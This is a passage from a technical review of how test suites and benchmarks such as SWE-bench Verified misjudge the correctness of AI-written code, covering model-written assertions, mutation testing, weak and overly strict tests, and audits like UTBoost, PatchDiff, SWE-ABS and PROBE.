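The ratio would be worse in practice, because tools of this kind keep only tests that pass on the current code. They would discard every test in the second row, and the researchers kept those only to count them. The exact percentages apply to one small model and to mechanical faults such as a flipped comparison, but any method that revises a test until it passes will push the test toward expecting whatever the code does.

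Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test forward through up to 49 later changes to the project. At the end, 83% to 91% of these tests still passed only on the faulty code. A developer who fixes such a fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

Hiding the code from the test writer helped in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. Hamidi and colleagues took tests whose inputs already triggered a fault, removed the expected outputs, and had a model write new ones from the task description alone. Fault detection rose from about 2% to 8%, averaged over 20 combinations of model and benchmark. In the best case it reached 29%, although the inputs there triggered 77% of the faults.

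Those figures cover only one of the three ways the researchers selected suites. For the other two, they report unchanged detection rates. They explain that new assertions don't change the inputs, but this is equally true of the suites that improved. The unchanged rates are therefore doubtful. The faults were also deliberately hard. Even so, a model that had both the description and an input that reveals the fault usually failed to write an assertion that caught it.

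### Checking properties instead of exact outputs

Tests can check general properties instead of exact outputs, and Jin and Chen suggested adding such properties to their filter. For example, reordering a list does not change how many values repeat, so a correct duplicate counter must return the same number for [1, 1, 2] and [2, 1, 1].

This property is true, but it doesn't catch the wrong program. Reordering a list changes neither its length nor its number of distinct values, so the surplus-copies formula also gives the same result for every ordering. The table compares this property, the two described earlier and a new one on that program and on one that always returns 0.

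| Property | Counts surplus copies | Always returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the list does not change the answer | Holds | Holds |
| The answer is at most half the list's length | Broken by [1, 1, 1] | Holds |
| Another copy of a value that already occurs twice changes nothing | Broken by [1, 1] | Holds |
| Joining the list to itself gives an answer equal to the number of distinct values | Broken by [1, 1, 2] | Broken by [1] |

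The last property is the strongest. Joining a list to itself makes every value occur at least twice, but a correct program still counts each value once. For [1, 1, 2] joined to itself, the correct answer is 2, but the wrong program returns 4. Any list with a repeated value exposes the bug, including the ordinary example that the wrong program handles correctly.

A property can be too weak, as the first one is, and a passing result doesn't reveal this. A property can also be false. Someone who has misread the task might propose that each extra copy of a value raises the answer by 1, which is true of the wrong program but not of the correct one. Properties written by a model need the same scrutiny as assertions written by one.

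### What a proof adds

A formal specification is a property that determines the correct output for every input. For the duplicate counter, it could require the result to equal the number of values that occur at least twice in the list. A computer can check a proof that the program satisfies this for all lists, including those no tester would think of. No such proof exists for the surplus-copies program, because it violates the specification on [1, 1, 1].

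Writing such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after Claude fixed bugs it had found. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

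No test suite could establish that, but the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. It also covers only memory errors, not whether the programs compute the right results. The wrong duplicate counter would pass a check for memory errors because it never crashes on a list of numbers.

A specification can also be wrong. If its author misreads the task and writes that the result equals the length of the list minus the number of distinct values, the wrong program can be proved to meet the specification and the correct one can't. A model that translates prose into logic still has to work out the rule, and models got that step wrong when they wrote assertions.

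Sion and April distinguish between what people want, what the specification requires, what the program does, and the conditions it will run under. Checking a program against its specification, by test or by proof, addresses only whether the program does what the specification requires. It cannot show that the specification matches what people want or that its assumptions about the outside world are true.

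Writing tests from a specification can at least expose unclear points. Sion and April deliberately left five questions open in one of their services. When Sonnet 5.5 wrote tests before seeing the code, it raised two of these questions in most runs. One was what ignoring case means for letters outside the basic English alphabet. Sonnet never raised either question in the tests it wrote while building the program, and neither did GPT-5.5.

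## Wrong patches that pass the tests of real projects

Developers usually submit a bug fix to a shared project as a pull request, a proposed code change that often includes a few new tests. SWE-bench uses those tests to grade every other patch for the same issue, but another patch can go wrong in places where the developers' patch did not.

### Tests that came with one patch

A change to one function can require changes in others that depend on it. In a Django task from *Probe to Generate* (2026), the tests check what `escape()` returns but never run `urlize()`, which handles links and relies on the same code. A patch that gets `escape()` right but neglects `urlize()` still passes.

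Some of the developers' tests, such as the one that requires the string "0-0-0" from Django's date field, fail correct patches. Passing them is therefore not always necessary for correctness, although *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the tests as necessary but insufficient.

SWE-bench also ignores existing tests in any file that the pull request didn't change, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something those tests cover. Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. When they ran every test file in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' patch passed, not counting tests of coding style and tests that fail at random. One of the 68 was supposed to save Django session data in an older format, but Django's existing code for reading that format apparently could not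 read the result. The test for this was in a file that SWE-bench didn't run.

### Adding tests with UTBoost

EvalPlus can add tests for a single function by varying the function's inputs. Adding a test to a whole project also requires deciding where the test belongs and which parts of the project it must load. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make these decisions.

GPT-4o first receives the issue, the pull request's tests and an outline of the project's files, and picks the three files most likely to need new tests. It then chooses among the names of the classes and functions in those files, reads the chosen code and selects the exact lines. For one task in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, it selected lines 693 to 717 of an existing test file. GPT-4o then writes tests to add there, given ten lines of code on each side as context. Yu and colleagues requested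 61 versions per task, nearly all at a high temperature. The average cost was $1.60 per task.

They ran the new tests on the developers' patch and on the AI-written patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the authors read the test and the patches and decided whether the original tests had a gap.

One gap was in the tests for seaborn, a plotting library. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, and a patch for the issue must make it handle missing data. The developers' test covers only data with missing values in both *x* and *y*. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from *x* and *y* separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The table shows how the patch behaves on made-up data, with a dash for a missing value.

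| *x* | *y* | What the agent's patch does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, –, 4 | 2, 4, –, 8 | Correctly fits the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 8) |
| 1, 2, –, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Raises an error, because three *x* values and four *y* values remain |
| 1, –, 3, 4 | 2, 4, –, 8 | Fits (1, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 8), although 3 and 4 were never a pair |

UTBoost added a test like the case in the second row, where only *x* has missing data. The developers' patch passes this test, but the agent's patch fails it. The case in the third row would be worse for a user, because the agent's patch would fit a wrong curve without warning.

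Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and new tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. That rate applies only to tasks with known gaps in their tests, not to the whole benchmark. The number of tasks with insufficient tests could be higher than 26, because the method needs at least one passing patch to compare with the developers' patch, which ruled out about 18% of the tasks, and a stronger model might have found more gaps in the rest.

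OpenAI's engineers had already screened all 500 tasks, but they were looking for vague issues and for tests that reject valid solutions. A test that accepts wrong patches could pass that screening.

### Failures that the grader overlooked

Yu and colleagues also found 79 wrong patches that had passed because SWE-bench misread the test logs. After running the tests, SWE-bench uses a small program called a parser to work out from the log which tests passed. In Django's logs, a test's name and result sometimes appear on separate lines. When this happened, the parser recorded a comment such as "Regression for #9362" in place of the test's real name.

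Correcting the parser changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. The 79 patches had failed tests that the developers had already written, so writing more tests would not have solved this problem. Yu and colleagues count 169 wrong patches in total. Since 92 plus 79 is 171, two patches evidently belong to both groups.

The total is small compared with the number of patches that passed. The two corrections together removed only seven of the 275 tasks the leading agent had originally been counted as solving, but this erased its lead over the second-placed agent. Of the 45 agents on the leaderboard, 11 changed rank.

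### What the 29.6% counts

Running all the existing tests can't expose an error that no developer thought to test for. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences between an AI-written patch and the developers' patch.

PatchDiff records which functions run between a developer's test and the changed code. It chooses up to ten of these that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change. It shows GPT-4o mini both patches and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It then runs each such test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary by chance.

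The tool found that 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the developers' patch on at least one test. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand to find out how many were wrong. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct, and could not tell for the other 51.

The 22 wrong patches failed in several ways:

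- Eleven resolved the issue but broke something else, like the SymPy patch that let imaginary coordinates through.
- Six fixed the issue for only some inputs. One was meant to let a scikit-learn method accept a setting between 0 and 1, but certain values in that range still caused an error.
- Three included an unnecessary change that altered the program's behavior. One Django patch repeated a line of code and so put duplicate items in a list.
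- Two contained plain coding mistakes. One tried to catch a type of error that it had never defined, which causes trouble only when the program reaches that line.

Half of the 22 also failed when Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests. Detecting that the other half were wrong required a new test or careful reading.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' full tests although PatchDiff had found no difference. That makes about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%, which would lower the three tools' average score by a little over 6 percentage points. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The range is wide mainly because the issues are vague, and a larger sample would not narrow it much. Neither figure includes wrong patches that both methods missed.

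### When a different patch is not wrong

An earlier study, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), had already found many correct patches that differ from the developers'. The researchers read 251 passing patches that an agent using GPT-4 had written for the original SWE-bench. They attributed 78 suspicious patches (31%) to weak tests, but judged 76 others correct even though they solved the issue differently from the developers. Nine of the 78 changed different files or functions from the developers' patch, which is suspicious but doesn't prove an error.

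An issue report often describes only a symptom and doesn't specify the right behavior. Suppose a user reports that the duplicate counter crashes when it receives `None` instead of a list. One developer might return 0 and another might raise a clear error message. Both patches stop the obscure crash, but each would fail a test written for the other.

In one of Wang and colleagues' undecided cases, for example, saving a figure to a file in the plotting library Matplotlib caused a crash because the figure contained an object, its canvas, that Python couldn't save. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out, so a reloaded figure has none. With the developers' patch, the canvas is still available after reloading. The issue doesn't specify what should happen to the canvas.

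Sometimes the developers' patch looks like the faulty one. Python needs a comma in a tuple with a single item, as in `(1,)`, and a SymPy function that converts tuples to text was leaving it out. The developers' patch adds a comma to every tuple, so an empty one becomes `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The agent's patch adds no comma to an empty tuple, so a tester who trusted the developers' output there would reject the better patch.

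In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both mistakes by having a model read the issue to decide what to test, then using the developers' patch to confirm the expected output. A test counts against an agent's patch only if the developers' patch passes it and the agent's patch fails it. A second model agent then rejects any test with a requirement that isn't in the issue. In the SymPy case, a test expecting `()` wouldn't count because the developers' patch fails it, and the second agent should reject a test expecting `(,)`.

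Yao and colleagues applied this audit to patches that had passed their benchmark's tests:

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Patches found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |

GPT-5.6 wrote the patches for the first two benchmarks, so the gap between them doesn't come from a difference in models. SWE-Bench Pro describes its tasks in more detail, so a patch has more requirements to violate. Models may also have seen more of the Verified answers in training, and a patch that resembles the developers' patch is less likely to fail this kind of test.

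DeepSWE uses tasks and tests written from scratch, partly to avoid the weaknesses of pull-request tests, yet it has the highest rate of the three. One task is to add assignments such as `a[::-1] = a`, which should reverse the list `a`, to a programming language. A passing patch wrote into the list while still reading from it, so [1, 2, 3] would become [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. The official tests missed this because they always used a separate list on the right-hand side. In another task, the tests checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. A passing patch made the file smaller by cutting off its end, which left it unreadable.

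These rates depend on a model's reading of what each task requires. Yao and colleagues also tried an audit that takes less work, reusing tests written for one patch on other patches for the same task. On DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 patches, only about half of which the full audit had rejected. They attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions.

The projects' maintainers apply a broader standard than either audit. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' accepting only 68% of the human patches they reviewed, all of which their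 projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers rejected some AI patches because they didn't work or broke other code, but rejected others for poor code quality, so the estimate doesn't measure how often patches behave incorrectly.

### Tests that are too strict as well as too weak

OpenAI's two audits in 2026 found problems in both directions, although the first had little chance of finding weak tests. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks:

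- In 35.5%, the tests enforce details of the implementation that the issue leaves open. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, loads a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a patch that calls its function something else fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check extra features. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
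- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark if all the unexamined tasks are sound. Auditing such tasks is a good way to find tests that reject correct patches, but weak tests are more likely to turn up among the tasks that models pass, which this audit mostly left out.

OpenAI first ran an automated screen on SWE-Bench Pro, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Coding agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task whose instructions call for a single space but whose hidden test requires two.

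The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (roughly 69), compared with 4.1% (roughly 30) in the agent review. Both counts may be low. Yao and colleagues found 219 wrong patches that passed the tests on SWE-Bench Pro, with at most two patches per task, so wrong patches passed on at least 110 tasks. OpenAI reviewed only the tasks that its screen had flagged, which could explain part of the difference. Yao and colleagues may also have counted violations that an engineer would consider minor.

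Aggarwal and Hu searched SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for the opposite fault, tests so strict that they reject correct patches. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and flagged a task only if both models classified it as too strict. This method flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that earlier reviews had classified, it caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

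Claude then loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and Aggarwal and Hu reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself. Of these, 61% now passed, though some are probably wrong. When Claude loosened tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failing patches passed, and most of the passing patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

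Loosening a test for a good reason can still let wrong patches pass. One loosened pylint test accepts any absolute file path that names pylint, so a correct patch passes whichever valid path it produces. But a patch that returns the wrong path `/tmp/pylint` would pass too.

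## Finding gaps in a test suite with coverage and deliberately wrong code

UTBoost and PatchDiff look for weak tests by comparing patches that agents have already submitted, so a gap can go unnoticed until an agent's patch exposes it. It would be more useful to measure how strong a suite is before trusting a pass, and software testers have two established ways to do this. Coverage records which parts of a program the tests run. Mutation testing puts mistakes into a correct program to see whether the tests catch them.

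### What coverage misses

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of the outcomes of a program's decisions that occur during the tests, so an `if` statement is fully covered only if its condition is true at least once and false at least once.

The duplicate counters so far were one line long, so any test covers them completely. Here is the wrong one, which counts surplus copies, written out in full:

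```python
def count_repeated(items):
    total = 0
    for v in set(items):
        copies = items.count(v)
        if copies > 1:
            total += copies - 1
    return total
```

The list [1, 1] runs every line, but the condition is never false, so branch coverage is incomplete. The list [1, 1, 2] alone gives full line and branch coverage, because the condition is true for the value 1 and false for the value 2. The function passes this test by returning 1, but it still returns 2 on [1, 1, 1].

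Coverage doesn't depend on assertions either. A test that calls the function on [1, 1, 2] and ignores the result also gives full coverage. Similarly, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that coverage can show that a test reached the code changed by a patch, but only the assertions determine whether the test would fail on a wrong output. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a line that no test runs could do anything and the tests would still pass.

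### Testing the tests with wrong programs

Mutation testing starts with a program believed to be correct. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every mutant. A mutant is killed if it fails any test and survives if it passes them all.

The table shows what five mutants of the correct duplicate counter return. The original counts each value in `set(items)` for which `items.count(v) > 1`.

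| Change | [1, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct program) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `> 1` becomes `>= 1` | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| `> 1` becomes `> 2` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `> 1` becomes `== 2` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds `items.count(v) - 1` instead of 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| `> 1` becomes `!= 1` | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only the first two lists as tests, the suite kills the first two mutants. The next two survive, including the familiar surplus-copies bug. Both survivors go wrong when a value occurs three times, so the suite is missing a test with such a list. Adding [1, 1, 1] kills both.

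No test can kill the last mutant, because `!= 1` and `> 1` are interchangeable here. It is an equivalent mutant, so it doesn't count toward the mutation score, which is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. The score is 2 out of 4 with two tests and 4 out of 4 with three.

Other variants behave differently from the original but are just as correct, such as a counter that handles `None` another way. A test could reject them, but it shouldn't. No program can recognize every equivalent mutant, and a person or model has to read the specification to judge which differences matter.

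Coverage and mutation testing can rate the same test suite quite differently. For *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) wrote 185 Python tasks with suites that cover 98.5% of statements and 97.0% of branches. These suites killed 82.6% of 4,008 mutants, and 684 survived across 154 tasks. The researchers didn't remove equivalent mutants, so the true score is at least 82.6%, and some of those 154 suites may have no gap.

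Jin and Chen's filter can also be interpreted in terms of mutation testing. If a fix and the original code both pass every test, the fix is in effect a surviving variant, so the suite may have a gap exactly where the model reported the bug.

A high mutation score is much less useful if the starting program is wrong. A suite that takes its expected outputs from the surplus-copies function can kill every variant that counts correctly, and so get a perfect score even though its tests require the buggy output.

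Hamidi and colleagues studied coverage and mutation testing on faulty programs that models had written. They built small suites from a pool of model-written tests, keeping a test only if it raised statement coverage, branch coverage or the mutation score. On average, suites chosen by statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those chosen by branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen by mutation score 32.2%. The researchers conclude that mutation testing slightly outperforms coverage, although it has the lowest of these averages. The best technique varied by benchmark.

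That experiment only chose among existing tests. Two newer systems, SWE-ABS and PROBE, start from the developers' patch and use surviving variants to write new tests.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens a suite

SWE-ABS first has GPT-5 read the issue, the developers' patch and their tests, and write more tests. GPT-5 then checks its new tests for requirements that only the developers' patch would meet, such as an exact error message or an order that the issue doesn't ask for, and loosens them.

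In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, one generated test required an error message to match word for word. The loosened version checks that the message contains "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of two columns. More patches can pass this version, but a patch that reported the same problem in different words would still fail.

The system then looks for code related to the patch by tracing which lines supply values to the changed lines and which lines use values the changed lines produce. It searches only within the same function or class, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the project. A coverage tool lists the related lines that no test has run yet, and GPT-5 writes tests to run them.

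In the second stage, GPT-5 writes up to two wrong patches per task. Each must contain a bug related to the issue and still pass the developers' tests. For example, one Astropy issue concerns a file reader that should ignore case, including in the word "NO", which marks missing data. The developers' patch converts the word to capitals before comparing it. GPT-5's patch accepts only "NO" and "no", so it fails on "No", but it passes the developers' tests because they don't cover mixed case.

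Three model votes then decide whether each variant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the developers' patch. SWE-ABS runs the relevant ones on the enlarged suite and acts on two kinds of result:

- If a wrong variant passes, the suite has a gap. GPT-5 writes a test that the variant fails and the developers' patch passes.
- If an equivalent variant fails, some test is too strict, and GPT-5 loosens it.

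The researchers ran the finished suites on 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The new suites rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank. The earlier UTBoost tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

The next table shows how much each stage contributed. A task counts as strengthened if the new tests reject at least one patch that used to pass.

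| Tests added | Tasks strengthened (of 500) | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Plus tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Plus tests based on the variants | 251 | 14.56 points |

Covering the missed lines strengthened only 8 more tasks, while the variants strengthened another 53. But over 70% of the fall in scores came from the first tests, before either technique was used. A capable model that can see the developers' patch evidently finds many gaps without being shown where to look. The researchers did not try the variants without the coverage step, so that step may be unnecessary.

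Some of the rejected patches are plainly wrong. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button, which creates a copy of a record. According to the issue, the button should require permission to add records, not permission to change them. One agent's patch required both permissions. The original tests missed this because none of them included a user who could add records but not change them.

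### The Django password

The main example in *SWE-ABS* is harder to judge. Django can open the command-line client of a PostgreSQL database, and the task is to pass the password to that client in an environment variable, `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables have to be text, so the developers' patch converts the password:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The original test uses the password `'secret'`, which is already text. The test runs this line, so coverage shows nothing missing, but it passes whether or not the code converts the password to text. Twenty-five agent patches left the conversion out and passed. The new test uses the number 123456 as the password. The developers' patch converts it to text and passes, but the 25 agent patches fail.

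Those patches are wrong only if a number is a valid password here. In *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring requested the change to make the code simpler and more reliable, and didn't mention passwords that aren't text. Django's earlier code escaped the entries in its password file with a function that works only on text, so a numeric password would probably have crashed that version too.

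If so, the 25 patches broke nothing that used to work. Someone whose password is all digits might still type it without quotation marks and expect it to work, so the conversion is a sensible precaution, but it is much less clear that the issue requires it.

### How PROBE uses surviving variants

PROBE, called STING in an earlier version of *Probe to Generate*, starts with the variants instead of new tests. It makes some by applying 32 kinds of small, mechanical edit to the code around the developers' patch, such as swapping `and` for `or` or making a condition always false. It makes others by prompting GPT-5-mini ten times per task for a plausible but slightly wrong patch that the existing tests are likely to miss. PROBE drops duplicates and variants that a model labels equivalent, then runs the original tests on the rest.

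At least one variant survived in 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 77%. The mechanical edits produced survivors in 50 tasks, while the variants GPT-5-mini wrote did so in 380. The developers' tests are evidently much better at catching crude mistakes than mistakes designed to get past them.

The 77% probably overstates how many suites are weak, because equivalent variants also survive. The evidence is firmer for 211 tasks (42%). For each of these, PROBE produced at least one test that passed checks for excessive strictness and that the developers' patch passes but a surviving variant fails.

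The researchers examined 77 of the tasks with survivors to see what the tests had missed:

- In 43 tasks, the tests tried too few inputs.
- In 15, they never ran part of the changed code.
- In 13, they ran the code but checked too little. One Django fix makes a loop over a paginated list return page objects, but the test converted each page to a plain list before checking it, so a patch that returned plain lists would also pass.
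- In 6, they ignored the surroundings in which the code runs. The password task is one of these, because its test never starts with `PGPASSWORD` already set.

Only the 15 tasks in the second group have the kind of gap that coverage is meant to reveal, which helps explain why the coverage step added so little to SWE-ABS. The password task also shows that the two systems can find different gaps in the same suite.

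GPT-5-mini then writes tests aimed at each survivor, using only the program's public functions. PROBE keeps a test only if it meets three conditions:

1. The developers' patch passes it.
2. At least one surviving variant fails it.
3. It doesn't depend on how the developers wrote their patch.

For the third condition, PROBE rewrites the developers' patch without changing what it does, and discards any test that a rewritten version fails. In the duplicate counter, a rewrite might rename `items` or turn `items.count(v) > 1` into `1 < items.count(v)`. A model also screens the tests for requirements specific to one implementation. These checks reduced 1,316 candidate tests for 236 tasks to 1,014 tests for 211 tasks.

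With the new tests, the scores of the top ten agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The tests rejected 329 patches, about 8.5% of those that had passed. Two repeats of the process from the start gave average falls of 7.1 and 6.2 points, close to the original 6.6.

### Why SWE-ABS has about twice the effect

The eight agents that appear in both studies lost an average of 14.6 points under SWE-ABS and 7.2 under PROBE, so the gap doesn't come from testing different agents. The agent that lost the most was the same in both studies, as was the agent that lost the least.

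The rule for keeping tests probably matters most. PROBE keeps a test only if at least one of its surviving variants fails it, so it can discard tests that would have caught an agent's mistake. SWE-ABS has no such rule, and its first tests alone lowered scores by more than PROBE's entire suite did. SWE-ABS also made fewer variants per task, so the number of variants doesn't explain its larger effect.

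The model that writes the tests also matters. SWE-ABS used GPT-5, and PROBE used the smaller GPT-5-mini. Results for UTBoost suggest how large this effect can be. It lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points in the SWE-ABS comparison, and by 2.4 points when PROBE reran it with GPT-5-mini on a largely overlapping set of agents. The model isn't the only factor, since with GPT-5-mini PROBE rejected 329 patches and UTBoost rejected 129. Only 14 patches failed under both, so even PROBE's suite leaves many wrong patches undetected.

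The remaining possibility is that SWE-ABS rejects a larger number of correct patches. Its figure of 19.78% for SWE-bench Verified is higher than the estimates from Wang and colleagues (about 11%) and the TestJack audit (7.6%). Those studies used other patches and may have missed errors, so they don't prove that the higher figure is wrong. To help settle this, researchers could run both sets of tests on the eight shared agents' patches and have people judge every patch that only one set rejects.

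### When stricter tests reject correct patches

Wu and colleagues point out that if a patch must pass every test, adding tests can't increase the number of accepted patches. SWE-ABS and PROBE reran only patches that had passed the original tests, so the agents' scores could not rise. Neither study could count a correct patch that the developers' own tests had rejected, and OpenAI had found many such tests in the same benchmark. A new test can also be too strict and reject correct patches, which can make the lower score less accurate than the old one.

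SWE-ABS checked for this by inspecting the new tests for all 500 tasks, and found 53 tasks with tests that required some peculiarity of the developers' patch. One task concerns pytest, a testing tool that crashed when displaying certain binary data. The developers' patch displays the data safely and happens to shorten it to 42 characters. A generated test required the output to be at most 42 characters, which the issue doesn't ask for. SWE-ABS rewrote or removed such tests before calculating its main results.

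They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues explain that this is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the suites rejected. One bad test could reject no correct patches or dozens of them.

In the published results, leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, which is about 15% of all the patches. The 53 tasks account for 23% of the rejections even after the corrections. Their original tests may have been unusually weak, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict, so 15% is the safer figure.

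Nobody has measured how many of the 2,184 rejections are mistaken. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches, but only to sort them by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, and had no category for correct patches. Some rejections may be based on behavior that the issue doesn't require, a problem that also seemed common in Shen and colleagues' study.

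PROBE has better evidence on this point, though from a small sample. *Probe to Generate* reports a review of 66 of the 329 rejected patches in which all 66 were judged invalid, although it mentions one ambiguous case elsewhere. Even if all 66 were invalid, a few percent of the 329 rejections could still be wrong.

PROBE's rewriting check would not have caught the pytest mistake. Renaming variables or rearranging conditions leaves the 42-character limit in place, so every rewritten version would pass the bad test. The check finds tests that depend on how the code is written, but only the model screen can find tests that demand behavior the issue leaves open.

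### Models judge the variants too

Both systems rely on a model's judgment before they use tests to decide. SWE-ABS decides by a majority of three votes whether a variant is equivalent to the developers' patch. If the vote labels a correct variant as faulty, the system writes a test to reject it, and every agent's patch that works the same way will fail. If the vote labels a faulty variant as equivalent, the system may loosen a test that was right to reject it.

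The votes matched human labels on 98 of 100 variants, far better than the reviewers did in Cuadron and Gupta's study. The task is easier, because the models see the developers' patch beside the variant. The sample may also have contained mostly wrong patches, since GPT-5 was instructed to write them. A judge that called every variant wrong might then have scored well, and the paper doesn't report the mix. The votes may not be very independent either. The paper describes three independent models but also gives GPT-5 as the default at every stage.

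A correct vote can still lead to a bad test, because a variant may resolve the issue without being equivalent to the developers' patch. The voting models' instructions partly allow for this by telling them to treat a changed value as irrelevant if the issue doesn't specify the original. This should exclude a variant of the pytest patch that shortens text to 60 characters.

The variants are also a poor source of correct alternatives for exposing tests that are too strict. Since GPT-5 is asked to write wrong patches, it produces an equivalent one only by accident. In one Matplotlib task, GPT-5 described a change to how grid lines work, but its patch differed from the developers' only in a missing comment, so any reasonable test that accepts the developers' patch will accept it too.

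People can correct tests by adding missing checks and removing unjustified ones, as Siddeeq and colleagues did for 135 of their tasks. A second researcher first looked for faults in each task's reference solution and tests. When the team regraded 1,890 stored programs with the old and new suites, 83 programs that had passed now failed, and 87 that had failed now passed. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall pass rate barely showed them, moving from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

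A fuller check would run each suite on many correct and incorrect patches. SWEPatchTest, a benchmark described by Wu and colleagues, does this with 619 tasks and 82,579 patches besides the developers' own. In the best setup, the generated suites rejected the original code and accepted the developers' patch in 59.29% of tasks, but they also judged every other sampled patch correctly in only 9.21% of tasks. The labels come from each benchmark's official tests, so some of the suites' apparent mistakes may be errors in those tests.

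## What a passed test suite says about correctness

A test suite can be informative even if it passes some wrong programs and fails some correct ones. Simple arithmetic shows how informative it is, which depends on where the tests come from, what share of the programs were correct to begin with, and how many attempts it took to get a pass.

### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose a bug shows on a share *q* of inputs. A random input misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent random inputs all miss it with probability

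(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 2%, 50 inputs all miss the bug about 36% of the time, and 150 inputs about 5% of the time.

The same formula puts an upper limit on the failure rate of a program that has passed every test. The limit is the value of *q* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

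*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 150 tests with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most about 2% of inputs. After 764 tests, the average for a HumanEval+ problem, the limit would be 0.4%. After three tests, the usual number for an MBPP task, the approximation is too crude, and the exact formula gives a limit of 63%.

### Why generated tests break the rule

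The rule assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the program will receive in use. For example, the wrong duplicate counter fails when some value occurs at least three times, so it will almost certainly pass a thousand tests on lists of five numbers drawn from 1 to 1,000. The rule then puts its failure rate at no more than 0.3%, which is true for lists of that kind. But on lists of ten customer ratings from 1 to 5, the counter is right only if every rating occurs exactly twice, so it fails on about 99% of random lists.

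Test inputs written by a language model are not a random sample. A model tends to write some ordinary cases and some that look tricky, which can expose a bug much sooner than random inputs would. But you can then infer little about the failure rate from the number of tests, and putting that number into the formula gives a meaningless limit.

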